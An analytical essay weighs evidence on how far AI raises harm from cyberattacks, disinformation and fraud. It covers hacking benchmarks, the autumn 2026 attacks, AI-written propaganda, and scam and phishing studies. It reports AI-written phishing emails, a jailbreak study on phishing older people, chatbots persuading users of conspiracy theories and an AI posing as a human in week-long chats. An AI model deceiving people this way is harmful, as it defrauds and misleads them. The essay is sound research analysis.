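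Expected harm fell for top-level espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The estimators suggested that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the estimators often gave a narrower range of possible values than the baseline had, which can lower the average even when nobody expects AI to reduce the harm.

These results are weak evidence about the size of the effect. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues also chose only scenarios in which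 they expected AI to make a difference, so readers can infer little about cyberattacks in general from "seven out of nine". They did not model how defenders would respond, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

AI has also improved since then. The estimates assumed a system that could solve 55% of the problems in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Anterola and colleagues report that the best score had reached about 93% by July 2026. They also report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No model released before 2026 had completed it, but two models released in April 2026 have, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A simulation is easier to attack than a company whose staff are watching, so these are not success rates for real crimes. But they show AI completing whole attacks, which earlier models could only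 help with.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of 2026, the surge in newly discovered software flaws did not lead to a comparable rise in attacks. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a similar rise in attacks. When Horne warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months, experts had still not seen criminals exploiting flaws at a matching rate.

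Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because attacks could rise markedly and still lag far behind the number of flaws. But anyone who took the quiet months as proof that AI would not increase attacks would have been wrong by the end of November.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers use hacking software that companies originally developed to test their own defences, and connect it to cheap open models or to illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC said that this made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and allowed more of them.

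Reports from other countries fit the same pattern. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

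### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC also said that attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses, with tools that gave the typical attacker no new capability. Kapoor and Narayanan say much the same about AI and disinformation, and in that debate the lack of anything new is a reason to expect little additional harm. But the NCSC found a marked rise in cyberattacks even without anything new.

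Horne's explanation was that organizations have tolerated known flaws "for far too long", and that attackers can now find and exploit them on a much larger scale. Before AI, many badly defended organizations were probably safe because nobody had got round to attacking them. In a hypothetical case where attackers used to break into 100 of 10,000 such organizations a year, the number of victims could grow a hundredfold without any new techniques.

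According to Martin's report on the rise, the NCSC does not think AI has made established security practices obsolete. An organization that applies them properly should therefore have much less to fear from the increase.

But these measures protect only the organizations that use them, and the NCSC says AI leaves those that neglect the basics with less margin for error.

Even a very good defence has to improve to keep harm from rising when attacks multiply. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attacks, and the number of attacks then rises eightfold. Eight times as many will get through if the defence stays the same, and it would have to stop 99.875% to prevent any increase.

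The lack of novelty may not last either. On 1 December the NCSC published a post with "a major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability" in its title. Its description of the autumn's attacks applies to the tools criminals were using then, and more capable models could give attackers new techniques as well as lower costs.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

A rise in AI-assisted attacks can overstate the increase caused by AI, because some of the attackers would have attacked anyway. Suppose AI-assisted attacks increase from 100 to 600 a month while other attacks fall from 1,000 to 700 because criminals are switching tools. The total rises by only 18%, from 1,100 to 1,300, even though AI-assisted attacks rise sixfold.

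Japan's figures avoid this problem because they include breaches of every kind. They don't show how many involved AI, although Nippon.com says many are thought to have. Sixteen days is also a short period, and a single break-in at a company that stores data for many others can lead to many reports.

Investigators often can't tell what AI contributed to an attack. Guo and colleagues found that most public accounts of AI-assisted attacks describe the final damage but leave out the steps that led to it. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms cannot keep up with the rise in attacks and blame AI, but that others disagree. If victims have to wait longer for help, each successful attack may also do more damage.

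We also can't calculate the elasticity from the autumn figures, because nobody knows how far the cost of an attack has fallen. If AI caused the whole eightfold rise in Japan by making attacks ten times cheaper, the elasticity would be about 0.9. If it made them a thousand times cheaper, the elasticity would be about 0.3, and the next fall in cost would have a much smaller effect.

None of these reports measures the change in total losses. The NCSC describes a rise in attacks, the Japanese regulator counts reported breaches and the FBI warned of campaigns. Together they make it hard to argue that cheaper attacks have changed nothing, but they don't show whether the harm has grown by a tenth or several times over. To find out, researchers would need loss figures covering at least a year. Comparing attacks that AI agents can carry out with similar attacks they can't would also help, because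 the first group should have grown much faster if AI is responsible.

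## Does more false content change what people see and believe?

A false story has no effect until someone reads it, whereas a cyberattack can succeed against a computer that nobody is watching. AI clearly increases the number of false stories, but people disagree about whether each story's chance of having an effect falls enough to offset the increase.

### Why a larger supply might change nothing

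In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that the consumption of false content is limited by demand, not supply. The average internet user reads very few false stories, even though they are free and easy to find while a lot of good journalism is behind paywalls. A small group of very active users does most of the reading. They trust institutions less or are more partisan than everyone else, but they don't have better access. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country but more popular in more corrupt ones, which is hard to explain if supply is the limit.

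If this is right, new false stories mostly compete with existing ones for the same readers. In their review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that these readers already agree with the message. Crude fakes are good enough for them, and even very good fakes are unlikely to convince anyone else.

An AI system can write a different message for every voter, but somebody still has to pay a platform to show those messages, and they may have little effect on the people who see them. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, and the effects were very small.

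Commercial advertising does slightly better. According to a large review that Simon and Altay cite, a 1% increase in advertising raises sales in the short term by about 0.12% on average. At that rate, doubling the advertising would raise sales by about 9%. If propaganda works similarly, a large increase in it would have some effect, but a proportionally much smaller one.

### Twenty to a hundred times

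AI can also help journalists produce better work. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) that AI would have to increase the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance towards misinformation.

The number is so large because false content is rare. In a made-up example, someone reads 100 news items a month, 5 of them false. If reliable news became 1% more appealing, this person would read about one more reliable item. False news would have to become about 20% more appealing to gain one item too, or about 100% more appealing if only one item in 100 were false.

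This is a good answer to the fear that falsehood will drown out the truth, but it doesn't show that people will read no more false stories than before. The person in the example goes from five false items a month to six, a 20% increase, and reading an extra accurate article on another subject will not undo the effect of the sixth false one.

False news is concentrated among a few readers, but that is also less reassuring for some harms than for others. If those readers have already made up their minds, more false news will hardly affect an election. But a riot needs far fewer people, and in a country of 50 million, one person in a thousand is 50,000.

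### From one fake to thousands

Kapoor and Narayanan took their 78 election cases from a list kept by WIRED magazine, and judged that 39 were meant to deceive. For each of the 39, they estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars.

AI adds little to a single fake with a large audience when a person could have made the fake without it. In one of the best-known cases, a robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The call played one fixed recording, so an impersonator could have made it. The US Federal Communications Commission later fined the person responsible $6 million, far more than an impersonator would have cost.

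The cost matters much more to someone who needs thousands of different items. At $300 each, 10,000 fakes would cost $3 million. A list of election fakes that journalists noticed one at a time is weak evidence about operations on that scale. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the low count could mean either that deepfakes were rare or that the list has many gaps.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied an operation that did need thousands of items. DC Weekly, a website in a Russian influence campaign, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until 20 September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites and changed little except the name of the source. From then on, they had an OpenAI language model rewrite articles with a chosen slant. The change is easy to date because the published text sometimes included the model's notes, such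 as one saying that the article favoured Republicans and Trump.

Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the period before, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The operators no longer had to rely on a few sites that already had the slant they wanted, because the model could translate Russian state media and add cynicism to mainstream reports.

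Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten articles from each period. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claim. The older ones increased it slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers found the website equally credible either way.

Copying had also been nearly free, so AI saved this operation little money per article, but it made the method more flexible. The site published about 94 articles a day on average, so rewriting them all by hand would have been expensive. If a writer could rewrite ten a day (a guess for illustration), the site would have needed nine or ten people working every day of the week, which a government can afford but most amateurs cannot.

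The study measures how much the site produced and how persuasive an article is once someone reads it. It doesn't measure how many people read the site or what they believed afterwards. If each article had as many readers as before, the site persuaded about 2.4 times as many people. If the same readers were spread over more articles, it persuaded no more people than before.

Wack and colleagues think most of the articles served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper when it published one of its invented stories, rather than to persuade anyone. The operators crafted these invented stories carefully and published only a dozen or so. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, buying luxury yachts. AI may have made that story more believable by surrounding it with ordinary news, but an experiment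 that compares individual articles can't detect this.

### Ways around the distribution problem

If distribution is the limiting factor, AI should matter most where it helps people distribute content. Campaigns often post the same message from many accounts, and X, formerly Twitter, has said it would suppress duplicate posts. AI might help campaigns avoid this because it can reword a message as often as needed.

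*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,200 people and messages from two real campaigns, one about the 2020 US election and one about Covid-19. Some participants saw copies of the same post, some saw versions that ChatGPT had reworded, and the rest saw unrelated posts. The reworded posts did not significantly increase belief in the false claims overall, but they did make people think that more of the public agreed with the campaign's story. Identical copies did not significantly change how much public agreement people perceived, but the difference between copies and reworded posts was too small to distinguish from chance.

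So there is little evidence here that rewording makes a message more convincing. It may help mainly by getting the message past filters. A filter that looks for identical text would miss the reworded versions, and the AI-text detectors that Dash and colleagues tried did not flag them as AI-written.

An influence operation can also reach people through outlets that already have an audience. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent journalists and write their articles. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, the operators tried to place almost 100 articles under seven invented names in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The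 Record, October 2026) adds that the operators' AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention.

The contrast illustrates the distribution argument, since the articles had the existing audience of whichever outlet accepted them, while the comments had no ready audience. Simon and Altay expect misleading AI content to have limited influence because most people get their news from a few sources they trust. But that protection depends on editors rejecting the fakes, and AI has made editors easier to fool. It is unclear from either account how many people read the articles or believed them.

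A propaganda campaign may work even if people don't believe it. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, write that Russia's influence operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about. They interviewed two researchers at Clemson University who had tracked invented stories about Zelenskyy through social media and into Google searches. If attention is the goal, surveys of belief don't measure whether a campaign succeeded. The limit on people's attention is also less reassuring, because a false story can succeed by drawing attention away from something else.

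### How often do the fakes matter?

AI fakes have become a much larger share of British fact-checkers' work. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) reports that confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of the fact checks that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. A year earlier the figure would have been 8%.

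This weakens one part of the case that Simon and Altay made in July 2025, their most recent full statement of it. They relied partly on AI fakes having been rare in 2024, when Meta reported that they made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers had found on its platforms during the elections. Meta's count and Full Fact's are not directly comparable, but Full Fact's own share tripled. The rest of their case, about demand and attention, doesn't depend on AI fakes being rare. The tripling also doesn't prove that people see more falsehoods in total, because AI videos may have replaced other kinds of fake.

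Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues then rated 112 items for their potential to cause harm such as unrest, abuse or damage to health. They judged that 46 had substantial potential and 66 had little or none. For 24 of those 66, the reason was that too few people believed the claim, which fits the demand argument. For another 19, the subject was too trivial.

The other 46 include false claims of the kind that have contributed to violence or illness before. But the ratings only describe what could happen. Fact-checkers also choose claims that are spreading widely or look dangerous, so the proportion of such claims among AI fakes in general is probably lower than 46 out of 112. Full Fact was certain about AI's involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases.

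### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

Unlike a post, which takes a few seconds to read, a chatbot can answer objections for as long as someone keeps talking. In 2023, Simon and colleagues considered whether chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". It is still unclear whether this happens on a large scale, but there is now good evidence about what a single conversation can do.

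*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The great majority of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief.

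| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Most of the chatbots could mislead people about as well as they could correct them. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information also made it much less misleading, though it could still mislead people somewhat by choosing true facts selectively.

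These are large effects for one conversation, and they count against the idea that people already believe all the falsehoods they ever will. They are also much larger than the effects of campaign advertising, but the comparison is unfair because people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory are easier to persuade than voters choosing between two familiar parties. Costello and colleagues measured belief right after the conversation, so their results do not show how long the change lasts without a correction.

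This experiment doesn't refute the distribution argument, because the researchers recruited the participants. A real campaign would have to persuade people to start a conversation and stay in it. Simon and Altay cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that AI can persuade as well as people can when the audience has to listen, but that traditional campaign methods are much easier to scale. If each conversation moves one person by 12 points, a campaign would need about 83,000 conversations to move a million people by an average of one point.

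Personalized messages, which need no conversation, have so far been less persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts, also cited by Simon and Altay, found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were not significantly more persuasive than its generic ones.

Costello and colleagues also found that when a second chatbot corrected the false claims, participants' belief in the theory fell below its starting level. There were also signs that the harm may not spread far. In the experiment with the newer models, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for the theory changed that share much less. This affects whether the harm compounds, because people who are misled but say nothing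 don't mislead others.

But people may still have become more willing to share the theory. The proportion willing to post in favour of it rose by almost 9 percentage points with Claude and with Grok, though both results narrowly missed statistical significance. With around 160 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase. Participants also got an immediate correction from a chatbot, aimed at the exact false claims, which people misled outside an experiment will rarely get.

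### When people come to the chatbot

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to mislead its users without first having to find an audience. In an interview in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice says that about half of Americans now use chatbots and a quarter use one every day. Simon and Altay think that all but the subtlest attempts to mislead users would be discovered and provoke a backlash, but they don't rule out the possibility.

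Outsiders have to get their claims into a chatbot's answers some other way. The Brennan Center tested whether leading chatbots would endorse familiar conspiracy theories about American elections, such as rigged voting machines. Every chatbot disputed every theory, even when the researchers kept challenging them. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, but the chatbots probably still did better at rejecting the theories than a social media group sympathetic to them would have.

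Those theories are old and plenty of articles debunk them, but a new claim is harder to debunk. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods.

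Simon and Altay had written that AI content could have more influence where there is little other information on a subject. That is often true in the first hours of an invented scandal. The Talarico case is only one example, and it is not clear how many voters asked a chatbot about him. But a falsehood in a chatbot's answer reaches someone who was looking for the truth, whereas most readers of false news are committed partisans.

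### Calling real evidence fake

Fakes can do harm even if no one sees them. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. It requires only an audience that knows convincing fakes exist, so counting the AI fakes people see or believe would not measure it.

The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim from that year's US presidential campaign that photos of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris had to be fake because her plane did not reflect the people. The plane was at the wrong angle to reflect them. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own photos.

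A secret recording of a private conversation would be much harder to defend. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that fact-checkers have particular trouble with audio, because experts often can't reach a firm conclusion and a suspicious voice may belong to a skilled impersonator. That uncertainty would help a politician deny a genuine recording.

Simon and colleagues reply that the excuse is older than generative AI. Donald Trump, for example, questioned whether the *Access Hollywood* tape was authentic years before ChatGPT. They think partisanship and existing trust in the speaker largely determine whether such a denial works. Their argument that the same capability was already available is fairly convincing here. Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real and that there is limited evidence of some effect, but they doubt that AI adds much to it.

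However, the excuse that a recording is fake can become more believable as AI fakes become more common. A small German experiment cited in *Don't Panic (Yet)* found that seeing deepfakes made people rate all types of media as less credible, even after they learned that the content was fake. If that holds more widely, deepfakes also damage the credibility of honest news organizations. Nobody has yet shown how often saying "it's just AI" helps a politician escape blame for a real recording, and this would be difficult to measure because researchers would need to know which disputed recordings were real.

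### Outside rich democracies

Simon and colleagues credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare in wealthy democracies, where most of their evidence comes from. False stories would have less competition in a country without strong institutions of this kind.

Some evidence from India suggests that the argument applies more widely. Chauchard and Garimella (2026), in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, analysed WhatsApp data that people in Uttar Pradesh donated around the 2024 general election. AI generated at least 1.1% of the images, and nearly all of those were harmless, such as greetings and religious or patriotic pictures. Cruder fakes were a cheaper and more persuasive way to deceive people. But the data cover only one state and the image generators of 2024.

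For *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) conducted 93 interviews in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, where they consider democracy to have weakened. They found that local political, economic and social conditions shaped politicians' use of AI more than the technology's capabilities did. Politicians mostly fitted AI into kinds of propaganda they already used.

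That supports the view that AI is not the main cause of the problem, but it doesn't show that distribution limits propaganda in these countries as it does elsewhere. A ruling party with friendly broadcasters can already reach people easily, so better content might be more useful to it than to a foreign campaign that has to build an audience from scratch. But such a party may already have had all the propaganda it could use before AI. Neither interviews about how politicians use AI nor experiments on American adults can show which possibility is closer to the truth.

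## Is fraud limited by scammers' labour or by the number of victims?

Most scams need someone to keep talking to the victim until the money arrives, whereas a false story can spread without further work from its author. An AI system that does the talking will increase fraud if scammers run out of hours before they run out of people who would pay. If they already reach everyone who would pay, it will mostly save them work.

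### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

In one of the oldest email scams, a stranger offers the reader a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa and later asks for fees to release it. On a website that collects these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named a different West African country. Naming Nigeria looks like a mistake, because many people associate it with this scam.

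Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that an absurd story makes sense for scammers because it saves them labour. Sending the first email takes almost no work, but each reply starts a long exchange that somebody has to conduct by hand, and most people who reply become suspicious and drop out before paying. An absurd story puts these people off at the start, so the few who still answer are unusually likely to pay. A more believable story would attract more replies and more victims, but the scammer would lose more from the time wasted on people who never pay than he would gain from the extra victims.

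Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Newcomers with little money may simply copy a cheap format that worked for others. The objection to his explanation of the Nigerian story is fair, but answering replies takes work whatever the reason for the story.

### When is a person worth the scammer's time?

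A scammer breaks even when the expected takings from a target equal the cost of pursuing them:

lowest chance of payment worth pursuing = cost per target ÷ amount taken from a victim who pays

Suppose pursuing one person takes $20 of labour and a victim who pays loses $2,000. Pursuing someone is then worthwhile for the scammer only if that person has at least a 1% chance of paying. If AI cuts the labour cost to $0.20, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and scammers can profitably pursue many people who were previously too doubtful or too poor.

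How many more victims this creates depends on how well the scammer can guess who will pay. In Herley's main example, a scammer choosing between a person who would pay and one who would not picks the one who would pay 90% of the time. The table uses that rate with the invented costs above.

| Labour per target | Victims per million people, if 100 would pay | Victims per million people, if 10 would pay |
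|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5 | 0.02 |
| $0.20 | 82 | 3.6 |

In the first column of results, cutting the cost of labour from $20 to $0.20 per target raises the number of victims about sixteenfold. At $20, 95 of the 100 people who would pay escape, because the scammer cannot find them without wasting too much time on everyone else. At $0.20, only 18 escape, so even cheaper labour could add very few victims. The scam therefore goes from being limited by labour to being nearly limited by the number of available victims. The scammer also bothers about 182,000 people per million instead of about 300.

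Herley found that when fewer people would pay a scammer, the number of victims falls much faster than the number of people who would pay. In one of his examples, the share of people who would pay drops from one in 10 to one in 100, and the number of victims drops by a factor of 24. There are ten times fewer people to find, and the scammer also has to be pickier about whom to target, so a smaller share of them are scammed. When people who would pay are already very rare, making them ten times rarer can reduce the number of victims a thousandfold.

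If a public warning makes nine out of ten potential victims immune, it also makes the tenth much harder to find at a profit. This effect has probably protected a lot of people, but cheap labour weakens it. In the table, a tenfold drop in the number of people who would pay reduces the number of victims by a factor of more than 250 when labour costs $20, but only about 23 when it costs $0.20.

Herley also recommended wasting scammers' time by having people pretend to be interested and never pay. This works much less well when a chatbot does the scammer's chatting, because chatbots cost almost nothing to run.

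### Emails written for one person

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI can do the labour-intensive part of targeted phishing. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. For some of them, an AI tool searched the web, wrote a profile of the person and used it to write a personalised email. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

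Of the people who got an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked on the link. The rate for the AI's emails was 54%, the same as for an email by human experts, and letting a person edit the AI's work raised it only to 56%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could be from about 35% to 70%.

The AI was not measurably better than an expert at persuading people, but it was far cheaper. Researching a person and writing to them by hand took 34 minutes, while the AI did both for about four cents. The experts also saved effort by sending their whole group the same email about research jobs, which worked for 25 people at a university but probably would not work for a whole town.

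Heiding and colleagues then estimated the profit. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that each payment is worth $136. An email that 54% of people click on is therefore worth about $1.73 on average. A scammer who spends half an hour on it loses money even at average Russian wages, which the researchers put at $5.47 an hour. With AI, each message costs five cents and takes perhaps a minute of human attention, and the scammer makes about $95 an hour.

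These profit estimates are probably too high. The 2.35% figure comes from legitimate marketing, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, which is what Herley's model is about. The comparison between AI-written and hand-written emails is more reliable because both would require that extra work.

The click rate may not carry over to other people either. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them clicked, which is 11% of the people but 4.5% of the emails. The emails came from templates, with no research on each person, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails. But even at 4.5%, each email is worth about 14 cents under the earlier assumptions, almost three times the five cents it costs to produce and send.

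AI may also help people avoid these emails. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious various emails were, it recognized 97% of 363 phishing messages. It raised no false alarms, but they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, so its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make it useless as a filter.

### A week of texting

Romance-baiting scams take much more labour than phishing. The scammer befriends a stranger by text over weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal groups run these scams. Most were low-level workers, many of them forced by traffickers to take part.

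In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them. The insiders' accounts closely fit the labour part of Herley's model. Workers ask about a target's job, family and investments in the first few conversations, and drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. If conversation took no labour, workers would have much less reason to drop these people.

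Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 22 people texted with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI system pretending to be one. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants installed it for the AI and four for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

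This experiment shows that AI could keep up a friendly relationship for a week without most people realizing it was AI. It is weaker evidence that AI would steal more money. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice, and the two partners recommended different apps. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than handing over savings. Since the participants had agreed to chat every day, the experiment could not test how many people would ignore the first message.

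The interviews suggest that AI had not yet replaced much labour. All 34 insiders who discussed AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. But they said trafficked workers were still cheaper than an AI system to run the conversations. In these compounds, AI was therefore doing more to widen the pool of victims than to save labour. Workers could now write fluent Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese to people they could not have talked to before.

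The price comparison is unlikely to last, because AI has been getting cheaper and police can easily find a compound full of captive workers. If AI made the chatting free, the same budget would fund at most 7.7 times as many scams, using the earlier fixed-budget formula for propaganda and taking 87% as chatting's share of costs. The real limit would be lower, since the people doing the chatting are the cheapest staff. Senior specialists take over to get the money, a stage that insiders considered too important to leave to a machine. If those specialists are already busy, any additional victims who have come to trust the scammers will have to wait.

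### What the loss figures show

Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). About 85% of this was fraud. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses.

Reported losses have grown fivefold in five years, from $4.2 billion in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fraud had already reached its limit. Part of the growth may come from more victims reporting, but even if the share who report had doubled, the underlying losses would still have grown 2.5-fold.

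The growth does not show that AI was responsible. Losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, and by 21% to 33% in each of the three years since. The yearly increase in dollars has become larger, but something other than chatbots clearly drove the earlier growth.

AI accounts for a larger share of scams in surveys than in complaints. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults, and 12% of the successful scams they described involved AI or a deepfake, as far as they knew. This figure is more comparable to the FBI's 2.2% of complaints than to its 4.3%, which is a share of money. The two figures also cover different groups of victims, since just 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey were reported to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement.

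Neither figure measures how much fraud AI has added. Both leave out AI that the victim never noticed, and a scammer who uses ChatGPT to correct his English leaves few signs. Every insider Gressel and colleagues asked about AI was using it, yet complaints mentioning AI made up only 2% of reported losses from romance scams and 7% of those from investment scams. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realize how much AI may be involved.

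The figures can also exaggerate AI's effect, because some of the scams would have succeeded without it. If AI appeared in 12 of 100 successful scams but ten of those victims would have paid anyway, it added two. If it was also used undetected in another 30, and 15 of those would have failed without it, it added 17. The 12% that Gallup found is compatible with either total.

The size of the losses is no better a guide. Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Most of that gap is because AI comes up often in investment scams, which have a much larger average loss than most other complaints. Among investment scams alone, the average is about $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $118,500 overall, a difference of 22%. Even this difference might only mean that people who lose more look harder at what happened to them,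 and so are more likely to mention AI.

A better test would compare what the same scammers earned before and after they started using AI. Police who seize a compound's records might be able to do this, especially if some teams adopted AI months before others.

### Getting hold of the money

Besides labour, the difficulty of extracting money can limit fraud. Herley counts someone as a worthwhile target only if the scammer can extract the money, and notes that few malicious programs "output cash". A gullible person with an alert bank may be worth nothing to a scammer. An unlimited supply of friendly conversation would be little use to a scammer who could not move the proceeds, as with the stolen passwords that outnumbered money mules.

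Cryptocurrency has loosened this limit. The victim sends the money, so the scammer does not have to break into an account. Complaints involving cryptocurrency made up 54% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and 74% of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. Easier payment may explain much of the growth in fraud. It also means scammers gain more from cheaper conversations with victims, because they can collect from more of the people they persuade.

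Victims' savings are finite, like the pool of money in the earlier fishing model, but there is little sign that they have run out. Reported losses among people aged 60 and over rose by 59% in 2025 to $7.7 billion, and that rise made up about two thirds of the total increase. The FBI also describes scammers offering victims of fake investments loans to put in more money, so a victim's savings are not a firm upper limit on losses.

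It is harder to tell whether scammers are running out of potential victims. Gallup found that 24% of American adults had lost money to a scam at some point, including 6% in 2025. Three quarters never had, but some of them may be impossible to scam. About four in ten of those who had lost money had lost it to scams more than once. That could mean scammers keep returning to a small group of vulnerable people, or just that some people are easier to find.

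If losses fall after banks, phone companies or police act, the earlier level was not inevitable. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, its effort against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. Those scams still took $7.2 billion in 2025, but the total would presumably have been higher without the operation.

A good defence can lower the ceiling on fraud, so a fall of this kind does not prove that fraud was below its ceiling. If a bank delays every suspicious transfer by a day, some people who would have paid will change their minds, leaving fewer victims to find. What happens afterwards is more informative. If losses stay down while scammers contact as many people as ever, payment was probably the limiting factor, and chatbots would add little until scammers found another way to collect. If scammers move to another payment method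 and losses rise again, something else is the limiting factor.

### How one scam pays for the next

Criminal groups can use stolen money to commit more fraud. Gressel and colleagues describe groups that employ software teams and AI specialists, train new workers and secure protection from local authorities. An identity for setting up a fake profile costs $70 to $100, and one worker had heard that a copy of an investment website cost a little over $200. The money stolen from a single victim of an investment scam could pay for hundreds of such purchases.

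Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scam company takes $10 million a year and spends a fifth of its takings on expansion. If each dollar spent on expansion adds 50 cents to yearly takings, the takings grow by 10% a year and are 61% higher after five years. If AI halves the cost of expanding, they grow by 20% a year and reach about two and a half times their starting level in the same period. The growth lasts only while there are more people to persuade and ways to collect their money. The interviews do not show what share of their takings scam companies reinvest, so real growth could be much slower or faster.

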